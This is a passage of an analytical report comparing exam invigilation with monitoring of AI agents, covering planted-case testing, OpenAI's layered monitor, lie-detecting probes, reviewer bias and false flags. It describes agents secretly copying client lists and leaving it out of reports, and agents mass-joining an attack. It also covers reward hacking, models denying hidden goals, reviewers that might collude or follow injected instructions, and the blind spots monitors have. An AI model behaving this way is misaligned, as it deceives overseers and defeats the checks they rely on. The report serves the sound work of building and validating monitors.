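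The results for honest students are also uncertain. Flagging none of 24 is consistent with a false positive rate as high as 14%, which would mean about 70 false flags in an exam with 500 honest candidates. The staff suspected one of the 24, which is consistent with a rate as high as 21%.

A test this small can expose a bad monitor, but showing that a monitor is good takes far more cases. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% confident that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of real cases. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of catching *n* planted cases without a miss would be 0.99 to the power of *n*. This falls below 5% at *n* = 299, so the monitor has to catch about 300 planted cases without a miss. In general, after *n* cases without a miss, the miss rate could still be as high as roughly 3/*n*.

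| Planted cases, all caught | Highest miss rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The table uses a one-sided 95% bound, because only a high miss rate would worry the developer. The stricter two-sided convention used for the Twente intervals would require 368 cases rather than 299. Under the table's convention, a single miss raises the number of cases needed from 299 to 473.

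All of this assumes the cases are independent. Catching the same trick 300 times shows only that a monitor can catch that trick. At Twente, three of the six cheaters relied on much the same blind spot, so the six cases provide less information than six independent ones would. A developer who wants to show a miss rate below 1% for copying data, disabling safeguards and sandbagging needs about 300 varied cases of each.

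Recruiting 300 paid cheaters would be a big project for an exam board, but an AI developer can rerun its agents. Testing with known cases therefore transfers well from exams to AI agents and is easier to do there. By the same arithmetic, the AI judge in Ghosh's study, which caught 55 out of 55 cases, has an estimated sensitivity above 93% for that kind of cheating.

### OpenAI's layered monitor

The monitor that OpenAI described in October 2026 examines the company's own agents in stages. Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which, according to SecurityWeek, inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. Layer 1 is a model-based reviewer, Layer 2 is an investigative agent, and Layer 3 is a further automated investigation, after which people respond.

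When each layer decides what the next one sees, their misses add up. If the probes and the reviewer each recognise 90% of the real cases that reach them, together they catch only 81%. Even a skilled investigator at Layer 2 can't recover a case that the probes have dismissed.

OpenAI reduces this risk by also sending on a random 5% of the cases that the probes clear. A single instance of misconduct that the probes miss has only a 5% chance of getting a second look. But if they miss the same kind of misconduct 59 times, there is a 95% chance that the sample includes at least one instance.

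A developer can also use the sample to estimate the probes' sensitivity. Suppose the probes' alerts lead to 40 confirmed cases in a month, and the random 5% turns up another 2. Each of those 2 represents about 20 cases, so the probes probably missed about 40 and have a sensitivity of about 50%. Because this estimate is based on only 2 cases, the 95% interval is wide. It runs from about 5 missed cases to about 144, so the sensitivity could be between 22% and 89%. Pooling several months or auditing a larger share could narrow the interval.

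Whoever reviews the sample must be able to detect what the probes could not. If the model-based reviewer at Layer 1 has the same blind spot as the probes, it will pass the sampled cases too, and the audit will find no problems. A developer therefore needs to examine part of the sample more slowly, and with more resources, than any layer normally does.

OpenAI also tested the monitor on recorded incidents in which its agents were known to have misbehaved. The monitor marked 79.6% of them as urgent and 91.4% for misalignment review, leaving 8.6% not marked for that review. An incident marked for review but not as urgent has been detected, but it may still reach a person too late.

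When weaker models reviewed the same incidents, the share marked as urgent was 20.4% for one and 63.4% for another. One can therefore tell little about a monitor's sensitivity from its design without knowing which model does the reviewing. A developer that switches to a cheaper reviewer should repeat the test. The same applies when the agents change, as Astra's shorter reasoning showed. Twente's results can also become outdated, since they describe one product as it was during the pandemic.

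OpenAI also replayed the Hugging Face incident through its monitoring, and it bases its claim of more than a day's warning on that replay. The replay is useful evidence that the company would catch a similar event, but it reveals very little about how well the monitoring would detect misconduct by a single agent. About 700 agents joined the attack, and one alert would have been enough. If a monitor recognised only 1% of such transcripts and its misses were independent, it would still have a 99.9% chance of flagging at least one of the 700. It would have far fewer chances to catch a lone agent copying a client list.

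### Probes trained on lies

Known cases can train a monitor as well as test it. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, built a set of 163,016 transcripts to train activation probes to detect when a model states something it believes to be false (*Telling FIBS*, 2026).

Nobody can look up what a model believes, so the researchers mostly used statements that the transcript contradicts. About three-quarters of the set consists of existing material with a follow-up question added. In one group of transcripts, the assistant gives either a truthful or a deceptive answer, and the user then asks whether it answered accurately. The assistant replies yes or no, and anyone can tell whether the reply is a lie by checking it against the earlier answer. Other transcripts come from deception games, from models under pressure to lie, and from assistants that misreport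 what their tools returned. The researchers estimate that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong.

The researchers trained four kinds of probe on this material. The simplest applies a separate classifier to each layer's activations at one position in the text and averages the results. The most elaborate, the axial probe, is a small neural network that compares activations across six layers and all the tokens in the last exchange.

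A probe for false statements seems a poor fit for hidden side tasks because the agent usually doesn't mention them. The accounting agent told no lie when it left the copying out of its report. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore add a question after each tool call, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They fill in the agent's reply themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No", and run the probe on both. "No" is true after an honest step but a lie after the agent has copied the client list, and the activations should reflect that. The suspicion score is the difference between the probe's two readings.

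Agents worked on ordinary tasks in simulated settings, and in some runs they also had instructions to carry out a hidden side task. The test used 700 runs from 14 scenarios in a collection called SHADE-Arena and 3,140 runs from 628 tasks in another called BashArena. A language model labelled each action as serving either the main task or the side task. The probes then had to distinguish the first side-task step and every step after it from earlier steps and from steps in honest runs.

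The results are reported as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen side-task step gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing would give 50%, and perfect ranking would give 100%.

| | Strongest probe | Strongest text monitor limited to actions |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| BashArena | 98.0% | 97.6% |

AUROC summarizes a probe's performance across every possible alarm threshold, but a working monitor has to use one, so the share of side tasks it catches can be well below the probe's AUROC of 98.7%. As a rough guide, suppose the scores of honest and side-task steps formed two bell curves of equal width. With the threshold set to flag 1% of honest steps, an AUROC of 98.7% would correspond to a sensitivity of about 79%, and one of 97.7% to about 69%. Real scores won't fit these curves exactly, but the example shows that a probe with an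 excellent AUROC can still miss many side-task steps, and that a one-point difference in AUROC may matter. These figures are also for single steps. A monitor gets several chances to catch a long side task, and many more chances to raise a false alarm during a long honest run.

The study establishes that probes can roughly match a text monitor at a tiny fraction of the cost, and that they improve with more training data. It doesn't establish that probes beat the monitors developers now use. The text monitors in the study couldn't read the agent's reasoning, whereas OpenAI's can. The researchers chose this condition because they expect written reasoning to become less informative, and the results for Astra support this expectation. They also left out some of the strongest available reviewers, including Claude Opus 5.5, because these blocked too many requests.

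The choice of question recalls the retuning at Twente. The researchers tried three wordings and used the most specific on BashArena, a direct question about a hidden side task, because broader questions produced false positives in its long runs. A developer would have to choose the wording before knowing how well it works on the runs to be monitored. The 700 runs from SHADE-Arena cover only 14 scenarios, and runs from the same scenario resemble one another, so the evidence is closer to that of 14 varied cases than the total suggests.

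Another experiment in the same study compared two models, only one of which had been trained to have a hidden goal. Both denied having one. With the reasoning removed, nothing in the transcripts showed which model was lying, so a text monitor could not have told them apart. The axial probe separated the two with an AUROC of 99.5%. At a threshold fixed beforehand on data like its training set, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. Exam boards have no comparable way to distinguish between two students who give the same answer.

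### What known cases leave out

Recorded incidents are those that somebody has already noticed. Tarre reported that, in March 2026, an earlier version of OpenAI's monitor had flagged every case that employees had reported. A poor monitor can also get a perfect score on such cases. Suppose agents misbehave 100 times, blatantly in 20 cases and subtly in 80, and the monitor catches all of the blatant cases but only 16 of the subtle ones. Its sensitivity is 36%, but if employees notice only 10 cases, all of them blatant, it scores 100% on those 10.

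The October figure of 79.6% is lower, but it may well come from a harder test and a better monitor. It still has the same weakness to some degree, because undetected incidents can't be in the record. The random 5% sample can supply cases that neither employees nor probes flagged, and the developer should add any such cases to the test set.

Tests that use instructed misconduct have a different weakness. The six students at Twente had permission to cheat, so they had less reason to feel guilty or afraid than real cheaters do. An agent told to carry out a side task may likewise behave differently from one that takes it up unprompted. It might plan more openly, which would make it easier to catch, or it might treat the side task as ordinary work and show fewer signs of deception.

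In the FIBS tests, the agent had read an instruction to pursue a side task, and a probe might respond to traces of that instruction. A spontaneous side task would leave no such traces. Hollinsworth and colleagues partly guard against this by counting the steps before the side task begins as honest, even though the agent has already read the instruction by then. A probe that responded only to the instruction would flag those steps too and get a lower score. Their experiment with the hidden goal is also reassuring, because the goal came from training and the two transcripts looked alike.

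The best remedy is to test on misconduct that agents commit spontaneously. Examples of reward hacking are plentiful. Goodfire found it in 50% to 96% of runs across three leading open-weight models and three common benchmarks, and Ghosh's agents cheated without being instructed to. Spontaneous side tasks unrelated to passing a test are much harder to collect, so developers will have to keep planting those and allow for the ways planted cases differ from spontaneous ones.

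Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats this as a limitation of the company's fixed evaluations, along with the question of whether test results hold in real use. OpenAI supplements these evaluations with monitoring during training and deployment and with adversarial audits. A monitor can spot a suspicious command more easily in an obviously artificial workspace than among a month of real invoices, so testers do better to hide planted cases in ordinary traffic. They should also plant innocent look-alikes, such as backups the firm requested, because otherwise a monitor could score perfectly by flagging everything unusual.

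### Letting outsiders run the tests

Most of the figures above for AI agents come from developers or from people who build monitors. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, also builds monitors and offers one called Watcher. It argues that monitor builders need a nearly unlimited supply of reliably labelled trajectories, and that tasks pairing a main job with a side task are a good source because the tester knows whether the misconduct is present. It adds that the supply must be easy to refresh because agents keep changing.

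Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and publish what they find. A developer would state its safety claims, and the evaluators would try to verify or falsify each one. By then, leading companies had promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Apollo warns that this may achieve little if the evaluators have too little access or money, or if the company ignores their findings when making decisions.

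In their later post, monika_j and Hobbhahn turn the idea into six claims about monitoring. The coverage claim is that monitors run wherever the developer uses its models internally, which was not true at OpenAI when its agents attacked Hugging Face. The capability claim is that the monitors would detect an agent that had gone rogue inside the company, which planted cases can test directly. Another claim is that the monitors themselves are trusted. This needs checking because developers often build monitors from their own models, so an agent and its monitor might share a blind spot or, in the worst case, a goal. The proposal covers whether anyone would notice the misconduct and whether the company would disclose it properly. It deliberately leaves out sandboxes and other containment.

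A first attempt is under way at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would spend four months there, looking for attempts by models to subvert their own or their successors' controls. They will examine whether training rewards such attempts, whether tests can provoke them, whether models make them during internal use, and whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable. Only the last question is directly about detection. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should be able to learn what the team was not allowed to see.

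Apollo has worked with OpenAI before and has its own monitor to promote, so it is not a disinterested examiner. It is still better placed than OpenAI to plant cases that the designers of OpenAI's monitor have never seen. OpenAI would have to let Apollo run agents within the monitored systems without warning the people who tune the monitor.

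## Using human and AI reviewers

In the accounting example, the monitor caught 8 of the 10 sessions with hidden side tasks and wrongly flagged 9 honest ones. A reviewer who examines the 17 flagged sessions can clear the 9 honest ones, which raises precision. Finding the 2 missed cases would raise sensitivity, but the reviewer would have to search the sessions the monitor didn't flag. People do badly at long searches for rare cases. AI reviewers don't tire, but they may miss the same things as the monitor or the agent.

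### How much invigilators notice

Caveon, an exam security company, sends undercover candidates into real certification and licensing exams to break the rules. Its report *Testing Proctors Miss More Than 90% of Cheating Attempts* (2026) covers more than 100 such exams, some remote and some in test centres. Invigilators missed more than 90% of the planned violations. In the remote exams, 60% of the undercover candidates finished the exam with another person in the room, and 31% left the camera's view without permission and came back unchallenged. Invigilators at test centres did little better. About half of the candidates there got a phone into the exam room, and 85% of that group photographed questions. Invigilators caught only 18%, always after the photographs had been taken.

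When invigilators did notice a violation, they usually gave a warning and let the exam continue. In *Caveon Secret Shopping Data Release*, Kim attributes this partly to the paperwork, refunds and arguments that follow when an invigilator ends an exam. Remote invigilators also watch several video windows while answering messages, so they are often distracted.

Caveon sells an alternative to conventional proctoring and doesn't report how often the same invigilators accused honest candidates. Its undercover candidates had training and nothing to lose, so they may have been calmer than real cheaters. But most of the violations were simple, and Bergmans and colleagues found that staff at Twente caught only one cheater in six, even with recordings to work from.

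### Long watches and rare cases

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth showed that people who watch for occasional brief signals detect fewer of them as time passes, an effect called the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that Mackworth found a robust decline after the first half hour. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* cites research in which half of the decline came within 15 minutes. Many exams last two or three hours, much longer than either period.

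A tired observer may become worse at telling signals from background, or may tell them apart as well as before but want stronger evidence before reporting one. Klein and Feltmate describe decades of experiments with conflicting results on which of these happens. They also suggest that the observer may simply have stopped looking. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still treat the cause as an open question. The cause matters because an exam board could ask hesitant invigilators to report weaker suspicions, but this would not help an invigilator who is daydreaming.

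Some remedies for the decline in vigilance work whatever its cause. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, while urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes reduced it markedly.

Someone reviewing a recording can take breaks and replay doubtful moments, which should help with tiredness. But people also miss more targets when targets are rare, even with unlimited time to look at each image. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues that first measured this. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

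Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) later tested the effect in a working clinic in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening, slowly enough that only about 1% of all the cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Months later, six of them read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those 7 were not too faint to see. The clinic and the laboratory differed in other ways, but the radiologists had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real.

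The loss can be even greater for very rare targets. In a screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses of rare targets to wandering attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

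These results are a good reason to have a monitor screen sessions before human reviewers see them. In the accounting example, 10% of all sessions involve copying, but 47% of the flagged ones do, so someone who reviews flags sees a real case about half the time. Real cases are much rarer in a random audit of unflagged sessions. Only 2 of the 83 (2.4%) involve copying, and in most real systems the share would be much lower. So the audit, which is meant to catch unknown tricks, puts human reviewers in the conditions where they miss the most.

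Planting known cases in an audit can help reviewers catch rare ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to search for a letter T that appeared in 10% of 250 displays. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays with a T and gave feedback after each one. Airport security does something similar by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. But when Becker and colleagues used two targets, the benefit for each depended on how often they had planted it. A developer who plants only examples of data theft may therefore improve reviewers' detection of data theft but not of other side tasks.

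Raising the share of targets also takes many planted cases. The 50 extra displays raised the share with a target from 10% to 25%. If one agent session in 1,000 had a real hidden side task, a developer would have to add 110 planted cases to every 1,000 sessions to reach 10%.

Most other remedies have done worse. Becker and colleagues list experiments in which researchers made people wait before answering, filmed them, or showed them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. None of these removed the effect. A second human reader has helped in some experiments but not others. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two readers.

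### Disagreement between trained proctors

The Duolingo English Test is a remote exam that universities use for admissions. Trained proctors review the recording afterwards and decide whether to certify the score. *Measuring Variability in Proctor Decision Making on High‐Stakes Assessments* (2024) found that some proctors on an English test were consistently lenient and others consistently strict. Duolingo calls the disagreement among its proctors small to moderate, and compares it to that among emergency nurses judging how ill a patient is. Proctors were more likely to agree about plagiarism than about whether a candidate had looked away too much. That makes sense, because a reviewer can compare a copied answer with its source, while a glance away is ambiguous.

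Duolingo retrained the proctors whose decisions stood out, tracked disagreement every month and introduced more automated tools. By one measure, variation in proctors' judgements about test takers looking away fell by more than half. But proctors can agree and still be wrong. About 90% of them agreed with the automated plagiarism detector when it flagged plagiarism, which could mean that the detector was usually right or that the proctors deferred to it.

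Some of the disagreement depends on who the candidate is. Belzak, Burstein and von Davier (2025), in *Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring*, found that proctors were less likely to report violations by people of a similar nationality to their own than violations by others. Decisions based on AI signals seemed less prone to this bias, though the evidence is still limited.

### A tool that summarised behaviour

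In *A Visual Analytics Approach to Facilitate the Proctoring of Online Exams*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) measured how much software can help a human reviewer. They recorded 24 people taking a mock programming exam. Each person answered one set of questions honestly and cheated on another, then reported where and how they had cheated.

The tool searched the webcam video and a log of activity on the exam page for four kinds of event: the face disappearing, the head turning unusually far, copying or pasting, and leaving or returning to the page. A head position counted as unusual if it was more than three standard deviations from that student's own average. For each question, the tool scaled the count of each event to between 0 and 1 across all the students, then combined the counts into a score:

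risk = *w*₁*n*₁ + *w*₂*n*₂ + *w*₃*n*₃ + *w*₄*n*₄.

Here the *n*s are the four scaled counts, and the *w*s are weights that start at 1 and that the reviewer can change.

Reviewers saw a block for each question, with wider blocks indicating higher risk. When they opened a block, they saw a timeline of the student's head and mouse movements, with suspicious events marked. Charts at the sides showed how other students moved during the same question and how this student moved during other questions. Clicking on the timeline played the video from that moment.

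Sixteen postgraduates who had worked as teaching assistants then labelled two sets of 20 short clips, one set with the tool and the other from the video alone. Half of the clips contained cheating.

| | With the tool | Video alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88.8% | 60.6% |
| False positive rate | 1.9% | 31.3% |
| Share of cheating missed | 21% | 50% |
| Average time | 374 seconds | 464 seconds |

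Guessing would have been 50% accurate, so people who watched the video alone did only slightly better than chance. The researchers gave them ten minutes to review about 15 minutes of footage, to imitate proctors in a hurry.

The tool directed people to suspicious moments and gave them a record of copying and page changes that people without the tool never saw. In one example, a student copied something and left the exam page while his head hardly moved, so the video showed almost nothing wrong. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the summary and how much from the extra record.

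Li and colleagues also give examples in which the rest of the display showed that the software's marks were wrong. The software marked one student's head movements as abnormal when he was having a drink. It marked nothing for another student, who was using a second computer behind his laptop, but the timeline showed him moving back from the screen and raising his head. A reviewer who received only a list of flags would have had no reason to look at him.

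*AI-assisted Gaze Detection for Proctoring Online Exams* (2024) describes a tool that leaves more of the search to the proctor. It plots where the candidate looked during the exam, the proctor selects an area of the plot, and the tool highlights the matching moments in the recording. The proctor can therefore investigate a suspicion even if the software did not flag it.

The participants in Li and colleagues' mock exam were asked to cheat, and mostly did so in common ways that the tool's designers had anticipated. If the error rates stayed the same in an exam where 1% of clips contained cheating, about 30% of accusations made with the tool would be correct, compared with fewer than 2% of those made from video alone. The error rates would probably change, because reviewers miss more cheating when it is rare.

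### Reviewers who follow the software

Some participants skipped video the tool hadn't marked, much as the Twente reviewers did. This saves time, but reviewers who work this way can't find anything the software missed.

Reviewers may also accept a flag just because the software raised it. Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025) tested this on Duolingo's proctors in *When Machines Mislead*. Duolingo has a model that analyses typing rhythm to detect candidates who are copying text from elsewhere. They chose 170 sessions that this model had not flagged and that proctors had already certified, attached a fake copying flag to each, and mixed them into the proctors' normal work. The proctors rejected only 50% of the fake flags.

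Duolingo then changed its instructions. Proctors could no longer cite irregular typing as evidence, because that only repeated what the model had measured. They also had to see suspicious behaviour in the video before upholding a flag. In a second test with 170 other sessions, they rejected 71% of the fake flags. The typing model wrongly flags about 1% of honest candidates, or 100 in 10,000. If proctors treated those flags like the fake ones, they would uphold about 50 under the old instructions and 29 under the new ones.

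Rejections of genuine flags also rose, from 9% to 13%. Belzak and colleagues see this as a drawback of more caution, but genuine flags include some false alarms. If 18% of them were false alarms and proctors never rejected a correct flag, rejecting half of the false alarms would give an overall rejection rate of 9%, and rejecting 71% would give 13%. So the new instructions may have let no cheaters through, although the data aren't enough to confirm this.

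In the first test, proctors rejected 68% of the fake flags on Western candidates but only 18% of those on Chinese candidates. In the second test, the gap narrowed to 87% versus 71%. Each group had only 17 to 30 people, but it is hard to see what in the recordings could justify the difference. A developer can run the same kind of test by attaching fake flags to honest agent sessions. A reviewer who upholds many of these flags adds little to the monitor.

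### Flags that nobody opens

On 24 May 2021 ProctorU (2021) announced that it would stop selling proctoring in which software recorded and flagged sessions without a trained proctor. According to its data, schools and testing bodies reviewed only about 11% of the sessions that AI tools had flagged. It also argued that software could put students under suspicion for rubbing their eyes or having a barking dog, and that checking the flags took too much of instructors' time.

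The exact figure is uncertain. In Times Higher Education, ProctorU applied the 11% to all the sessions it recorded, not just the flagged ones. It also cited a University of Iowa audit in which faculty had reviewed 14% of flagged sessions, but EFF, a digital rights group, describes the 14% as the share of faculty members who looked at their results. ProctorU had a reason to publicise low figures because it was promoting its human proctors. Even so, all of these versions suggest that most flags went unread.

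ProctorU estimates that reviewing a 60-minute exam for 150 students can take nine hours. Watching all the footage would take 150 hours, so an instructor who finishes in nine skips most of it, spending an average of 3.6 minutes on each student.

The effect on detection is severe. Suppose people open a share *r* of the flags and recognise a share *h* of the real cases they see. With coverage *c* and monitor sensitivity *s*,

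share of real cases confirmed = *csrh*.

If software with full coverage flags 80% of cheating, instructors open 11% of the flags, and reviewers recognise 79% of real cases, as Li and colleagues' participants did with the tool, an institution would confirm only 7% of the cheating. It could do somewhat better if instructors opened the most suspicious sessions first. Doubling the share of flags opened would help far more than any improvement in the software.

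A flag that nobody reviews can also harm honest students. EFF argues that some instructors have punished students based on the flag alone. The review rates don't show how often this happened, because an instructor who doesn't watch the recording may simply ignore the flag.

### AI reviewers and independence

An AI reviewer can open every flag, and every unflagged session too if the developer pays for it, so *r* can reach 100%. It doesn't get bored, and if each trajectory goes to a fresh copy of the model, it won't come to expect honest sessions after a long run of them, as radiologists come to expect normal scans. This is developers' clearest advantage over exam boards, but it mainly solves the problem of quantity. The value of the review still depends on *h*.

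Adding a second AI reviewer helps only to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. If each reviewer misses a share *m* of real cases and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, then

share missed by both = *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

If two reviewers each miss 20% of cases, both miss the same case 4% of the time when their errors are independent, 12% when their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 20% when they have identical blind spots.

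A developer can measure how much two reviewers' misses overlap by using planted cases. Suppose the first reviewer misses 60 out of 300. A newer version of the same model misses only 45, but 40 of those are among the same 60. A weaker model from another company misses 75, of which 15 are among the 60. The weaker model is the better second reviewer, even though it misses more cases on its own, because adding it leaves only 15 cases undetected instead of 40. Each extra reviewer also adds false alarms, so the developer should test both pairs on honest sessions too.

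In early 2026 OpenAI mainly used its most capable model to monitor its internal coding agents. Ability matters, since weaker reviewers did much worse on the incidents OpenAI had recorded. OpenAI also ran other monitors on each trajectory, including older models. But models from one company probably share much of their training data and many methods, so several of them may not amount to several independent reviewers. A small model trained on a larger one's outputs could also inherit its faults.

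A reviewer model trained similarly to the agent may also judge actions the way the agent does. Astra often described its workarounds as ordinary code cleanup, and a reviewer with the same training might accept that description. This would resemble the leniency of Duolingo's proctors towards people of their own nationality, although the causes are surely different. In the worst case, a reviewer that shared the agent's goal could detect the misconduct and deliberately not report it. Planted cases may not reveal this if the reviewer can tell that they are tests.

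Unlike an invigilator, an AI reviewer can also be misled by the text it reads, much of which is written by the agent under review and may contain false claims of permission or instructions addressed to the reviewer. The reviewer should therefore get the user's request from a record that the agent can't edit.

People and models make different mistakes, which is a reason to keep some human review even where models detect more on average. Most of that benefit disappears if people see only the cases an AI reviewer forwards to them, or if they read its verdict before looking at the evidence.

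### Live or later review

ProctorU argued in Times Higher Education that a live proctor can correct a candidate's behaviour before it becomes a case for faculty to judge. Duolingo prefers later review because its proctors can pause or slow the recording and judge the whole session instead of a few moments. Each company is defending its own product, but both arguments have merit. The choice between live and later review depends on when the harm becomes irreversible.

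| Harm | When it becomes hard to undo | Latest useful review |
|---|---|---|
| Undeserved exam score | When the score is used | Before certification |
| Stolen exam questions | When the candidate takes a copy | During the exam |
| Client list copied to an internal folder | When somebody misuses the copy | Soon after the session |
| Client list sent outside the firm | When the transfer finishes | Before the command runs |
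| Sabotaged code | When the code goes into use | Before release |

Duolingo can review tests after they end because it withholds the certificate until a proctor has decided. Later review doesn't stop people from stealing questions, and live invigilators in Caveon's test centres didn't stop them either. A live reviewer prevents harm only if they notice the misconduct in time and are willing to interrupt.

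Agents act too quickly for a person to approve every command, so live review has to be mostly automatic, with a person deciding what happens after the system pauses a session. Someone still has to review the finished session, because some misconduct shows only in the full sequence of commands.

### Dividing the work

Software should do the monitoring that every action requires. At the accounting firm, it would log each command in a place the agent can't reach and pause any transfer to an unfamiliar address before it ran. A developer could also run activation probes on the session. But neither fixed rules nor probes can determine whether the firm would have wanted a particular copy of its client list to be made.

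The AI reviewer should read every session in full, including those the software did not flag. If reading all the unflagged sessions costs too much, it should read a random share of them. Its report should identify the command it objects to and explain why nothing in the firm's request called for it. A second model that catches planted cases the first one misses should review the sessions where an undetected side task would do the most damage.

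People should decide what happens to flagged sessions, and the firm should give them enough time to open every one. They should look at the commands and the request before they see the AI reviewer's verdict. Belzak and colleagues didn't test that order, but it should make people less likely to uphold a flag out of deference to the AI. The same people should also audit some unflagged sessions in short shifts, with planted cases mixed in and a tool for searching the whole record.

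## Setting the alarm threshold and counting false alarms

If people are to review every flag, someone has to decide how many flags there will be. Most monitors give each session a score and flag it if the score reaches the alarm threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more misconduct but also flags more honest sessions. How much a reviewer can trust a flag depends heavily on the base rate of misconduct, which the person setting the threshold usually doesn't know.

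### Why flags for rare misconduct are usually wrong

The precision formula from the accounting example comes from counting flags. Suppose a monitor with sensitivity *s* and false positive rate *f* scores *N* sessions, and a share *b* of them contain misconduct. It raises *sNb* correct flags and *fN*(1 − *b*) false ones. Dividing the correct flags by the total gives the formula, because *N* cancels. Dividing them by the false flags instead gives a version that is easier to use:

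correct flags per false flag = (*s*/*f*) × *b*/(1 − *b*).

The ratio of a monitor's sensitivity to its false positive rate, *s*/*f*, is how many times more likely it is to flag a real case than an honest session. For a monitor with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, the ratio is 16. If there is one real case for every 16 honest sessions, half of this monitor's flags are correct. If there is one for every 10,000, it raises 625 false flags for each correct one.

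The rates have to describe the unit a reviewer opens, which may be a whole run rather than a single step. Suppose a monitor flags 1% of an agent's honest steps. If a run has 200 steps and the errors are independent, 87% of honest runs will contain at least one flag. Keeping that figure to 5% would require flagging at most about 0.026% of honest steps. Likewise, a student who sits 20 exams with a 5% chance of a false flag in each has a 64% chance of getting at least one false flag.

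### California's October 2020 bar exam

In October 2020, nearly 9,000 people took California's bar exam, the licensing exam for lawyers, online with software from ExamSoft. The software flagged 3,190 of them, according to State Bar figures reported by EFF. After further review, the Bar implicated only 47 of those flagged, or about 1.5%, according to EFF. If the other flagged examinees were honest, the false positive rate was about 35%.

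The notices that examinees received help explain why it was so high. Some examinees got notices because their eyes had been out of view for a long time, and others because the software had detected no sound. Many people with Lenovo laptops seem to have got flags because the software couldn't use the internal microphone, although the microphone had caused them no trouble in the practice exam. Some examinees reportedly got flags for using a phone to call technical support.

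Raising the threshold is a poor way to reduce false flags from faulty microphones, because the silence isn't evidence of cheating, however long it lasts. Ignoring missing sound on the affected laptops would have removed false flags with little loss of sensitivity.

The 1.5% is the software's precision only if the reviewers were right about everyone. The Bar's rules required clear and convincing evidence of a violation, so the reviewers may have cleared some people who had cheated.

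The figures reveal nothing about cheaters among the roughly 5,800 people the software did not flag. The Bar would have reported the same 3,190 flags and 47 implicated examinees in each of these cases:

| Cheaters the software did not flag | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 86 | 35% |
| 500 | 9% |

If 86 unflagged examinees had cheated, cheating would have been equally common among flagged and unflagged examinees, and the software would have done no better than flagging 35% of examinees at random. Estimating how many unflagged examinees cheated would have required auditing a random sample of their recordings.

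ExamSoft told the US Senate that trained human proctors review its recordings and that a second person looks at any discrepancies. EFF asks why so many false flags remained in California if the recordings there were reviewed this way. Human review evidently doesn't guarantee that most of the remaining flags are correct.

### What false flags cost people

An examinee whom the Bar eventually cleared could still face a difficult few months. The Bar asked examinees to answer its notices within 10 days, but gave them only a short summary of the alleged violation and did not let them see the video. Law school deans pointed out that anyone who appealed would have their score withheld and couldn't apply for another exam in the meantime. EFF, which campaigns against proctoring software, may have heard mostly from the people worst affected, but the delay would have been a problem for any graduate waiting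 for a licence.

Flags also take up reviewers' time. If each took 10 minutes, reviewing 3,190 flags would have taken about 530 hours, or 11 hours for every person the Bar implicated.

Some of the distress starts before the software flags anyone. Black students quoted in *Proctorio Is Using Racist Algorithms to Detect Faces* said that the software failed to recognise them every time they took a test, or that they feared it would lock them out if they moved out of perfect lighting. The Christian Science Monitor's *Online exams raise concerns of racial bias in facial recognition* describes a law student, Areeb Khan, whose face Examplify could not identify when he tried to take a practice bar exam. The software reported poor lighting, so he tried again in his bathroom, the brightest room in his apartment.

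### Unequal error rates

An overall false positive rate can hide large differences between groups. In *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (2022), Yoder-Himes, Asif and colleagues examined the reports that Respondus Monitor, a widely used program, produced on 357 students in four large science courses at the University of Louisville in autumn 2020. They sorted the students by skin tone using photographs taken at the start of the exam.

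| Average per student | Darker skin (41) | Medium skin (187) | Lighter skin (129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flags | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| Flags for a missing face | 4.79 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| Share of exam with face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |
| Share of exam time flagged | 7.6% | 3.3% | 1.6% |

Flags for a missing face account for about four-fifths of the gap between students with darker and lighter skin. Men and women got similar numbers of flags overall, but women with darker skin were 5.6 times as likely to be flagged as women with lighter skin.

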